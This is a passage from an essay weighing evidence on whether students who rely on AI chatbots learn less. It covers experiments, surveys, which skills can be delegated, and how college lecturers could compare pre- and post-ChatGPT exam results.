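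Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported that scientists warned against reading too much into the study. A fair headline would have been that people think less about an essay while ChatGPT writes it.

Other evidence for a lasting decline comes mainly from surveys. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students, from which researchers proposed a cycle in which students who delegate work to AI become less able to work alone, and so delegate more. This is plausible, and the fractions experiments could show the start of such a cycle, but a survey can't rule out the simpler possibility that students who already find the work hard use AI more.

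### Which skills can students hand over?

Perhaps some of this loss doesn't matter. Hardly anyone now learns to calculate square roots by hand, and few people think less clearly as a result. If AI can write routine code or check grammar, students could spend the time on harder things. On this view, an exam without AI measures a skill that nobody will need.

Bastani and colleagues accept the comparison with calculators but see two differences. AI covers a much wider range of skills, many of them basic to other work, and it is unreliable, so people need to be able to check it. The point about reliability was stronger in 2023, when their chatbot got half the answers wrong. If models keep improving, schools will find it harder to justify teaching algebra only so that students can catch a chatbot's mistakes.

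Checking an answer usually takes less skill than finding it. A pupil who can't find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to a given line can still test a chatbot's answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, by substituting the point's coordinates. She gets −4 − 9 + 13 = 0, so the point is on the line. But she also has to know that parallel lines have the same slope, or she will accept any line through that point. And if she misread the question when she typed it in, only someone who understands the topic will notice that the chatbot has correctly answered a different problem.

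Judging an AI's answer is harder when there is no quick way to check it. A student who asks for the causes of a famine needs to know some history to notice that an important one is missing. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, cites research finding that non-experts lack the grounding to judge AI's contributions at all. It adds that where learning resources are limited, as in the Global South, protecting understanding is essential to building local expertise. That would apply to many Indian colleges.

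Shen and Tamkin think programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands, but will still have to read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it to supervise AI. A similar division of skills would work in other subjects. A history student can probably let AI format her footnotes, but not judge whether a source supports her claim.

Experts can hand more work to AI because they already have these skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. But expertise in one area doesn't always carry over to another. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even programmers with more than seven years' experience learned less with AI, because the library was new to them. Experts may also not bother to check the AI's work. FutureEd reports that Alp Sungu, who worked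 on the Turkish study, suspects that teachers also use AI to replace their own work, with "very minimal interaction".

The case for practising without AI is therefore strongest for beginners, and for skills they will later need to judge AI's work. It is a weak argument for keeping everything already on a syllabus. A department that wants students to practise a skill without AI should be able to explain what they will use that skill for.

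### What could the faculty know?

College lecturers are well placed to notice that some students no longer do the work, because they see both assignments completed with AI and exams written without it. They may have students who submit excellent essays but can't explain them. The Turkish experiment shows that this pattern can be real, since the same pupils had better practice scores and worse exam scores.

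Her experience is a much poorer guide to the average student. She notices when a student pastes in a chatbot's essay, but she can't tell which students finally understood entropy after asking a chatbot for three explanations. Many of the schoolteachers in JanAI's survey who worried about dependence could likewise see pupils' finished homework but not how pupils had done it.

She also can't see what would have happened without AI. If this year's students reason less well than those of 2019, the cause could be ChatGPT, but it could also be pandemic school closures, a larger and less selective intake, or other changes in students' habits since then.

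The experiments support a narrow version of the faculty's worry, if relying "too heavily" on AI means letting a chatbot do the practice. Students who do this are likely to learn less of that material and do worse on similar problems soon afterwards. There is only tentative evidence that they also give up sooner. The experiments don't support the broader prediction that students will lose the ability to think independently, but nobody has tested it for long enough to rule it out.

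A college could get better evidence from its own files. Many departments still have exam papers and marked scripts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A lecturer could set a few of the old questions again, under the same supervision, and ask a colleague to mark both sets of answers without knowing the year. This would show whether there had been a decline, but wouldn't prove that AI caused it.
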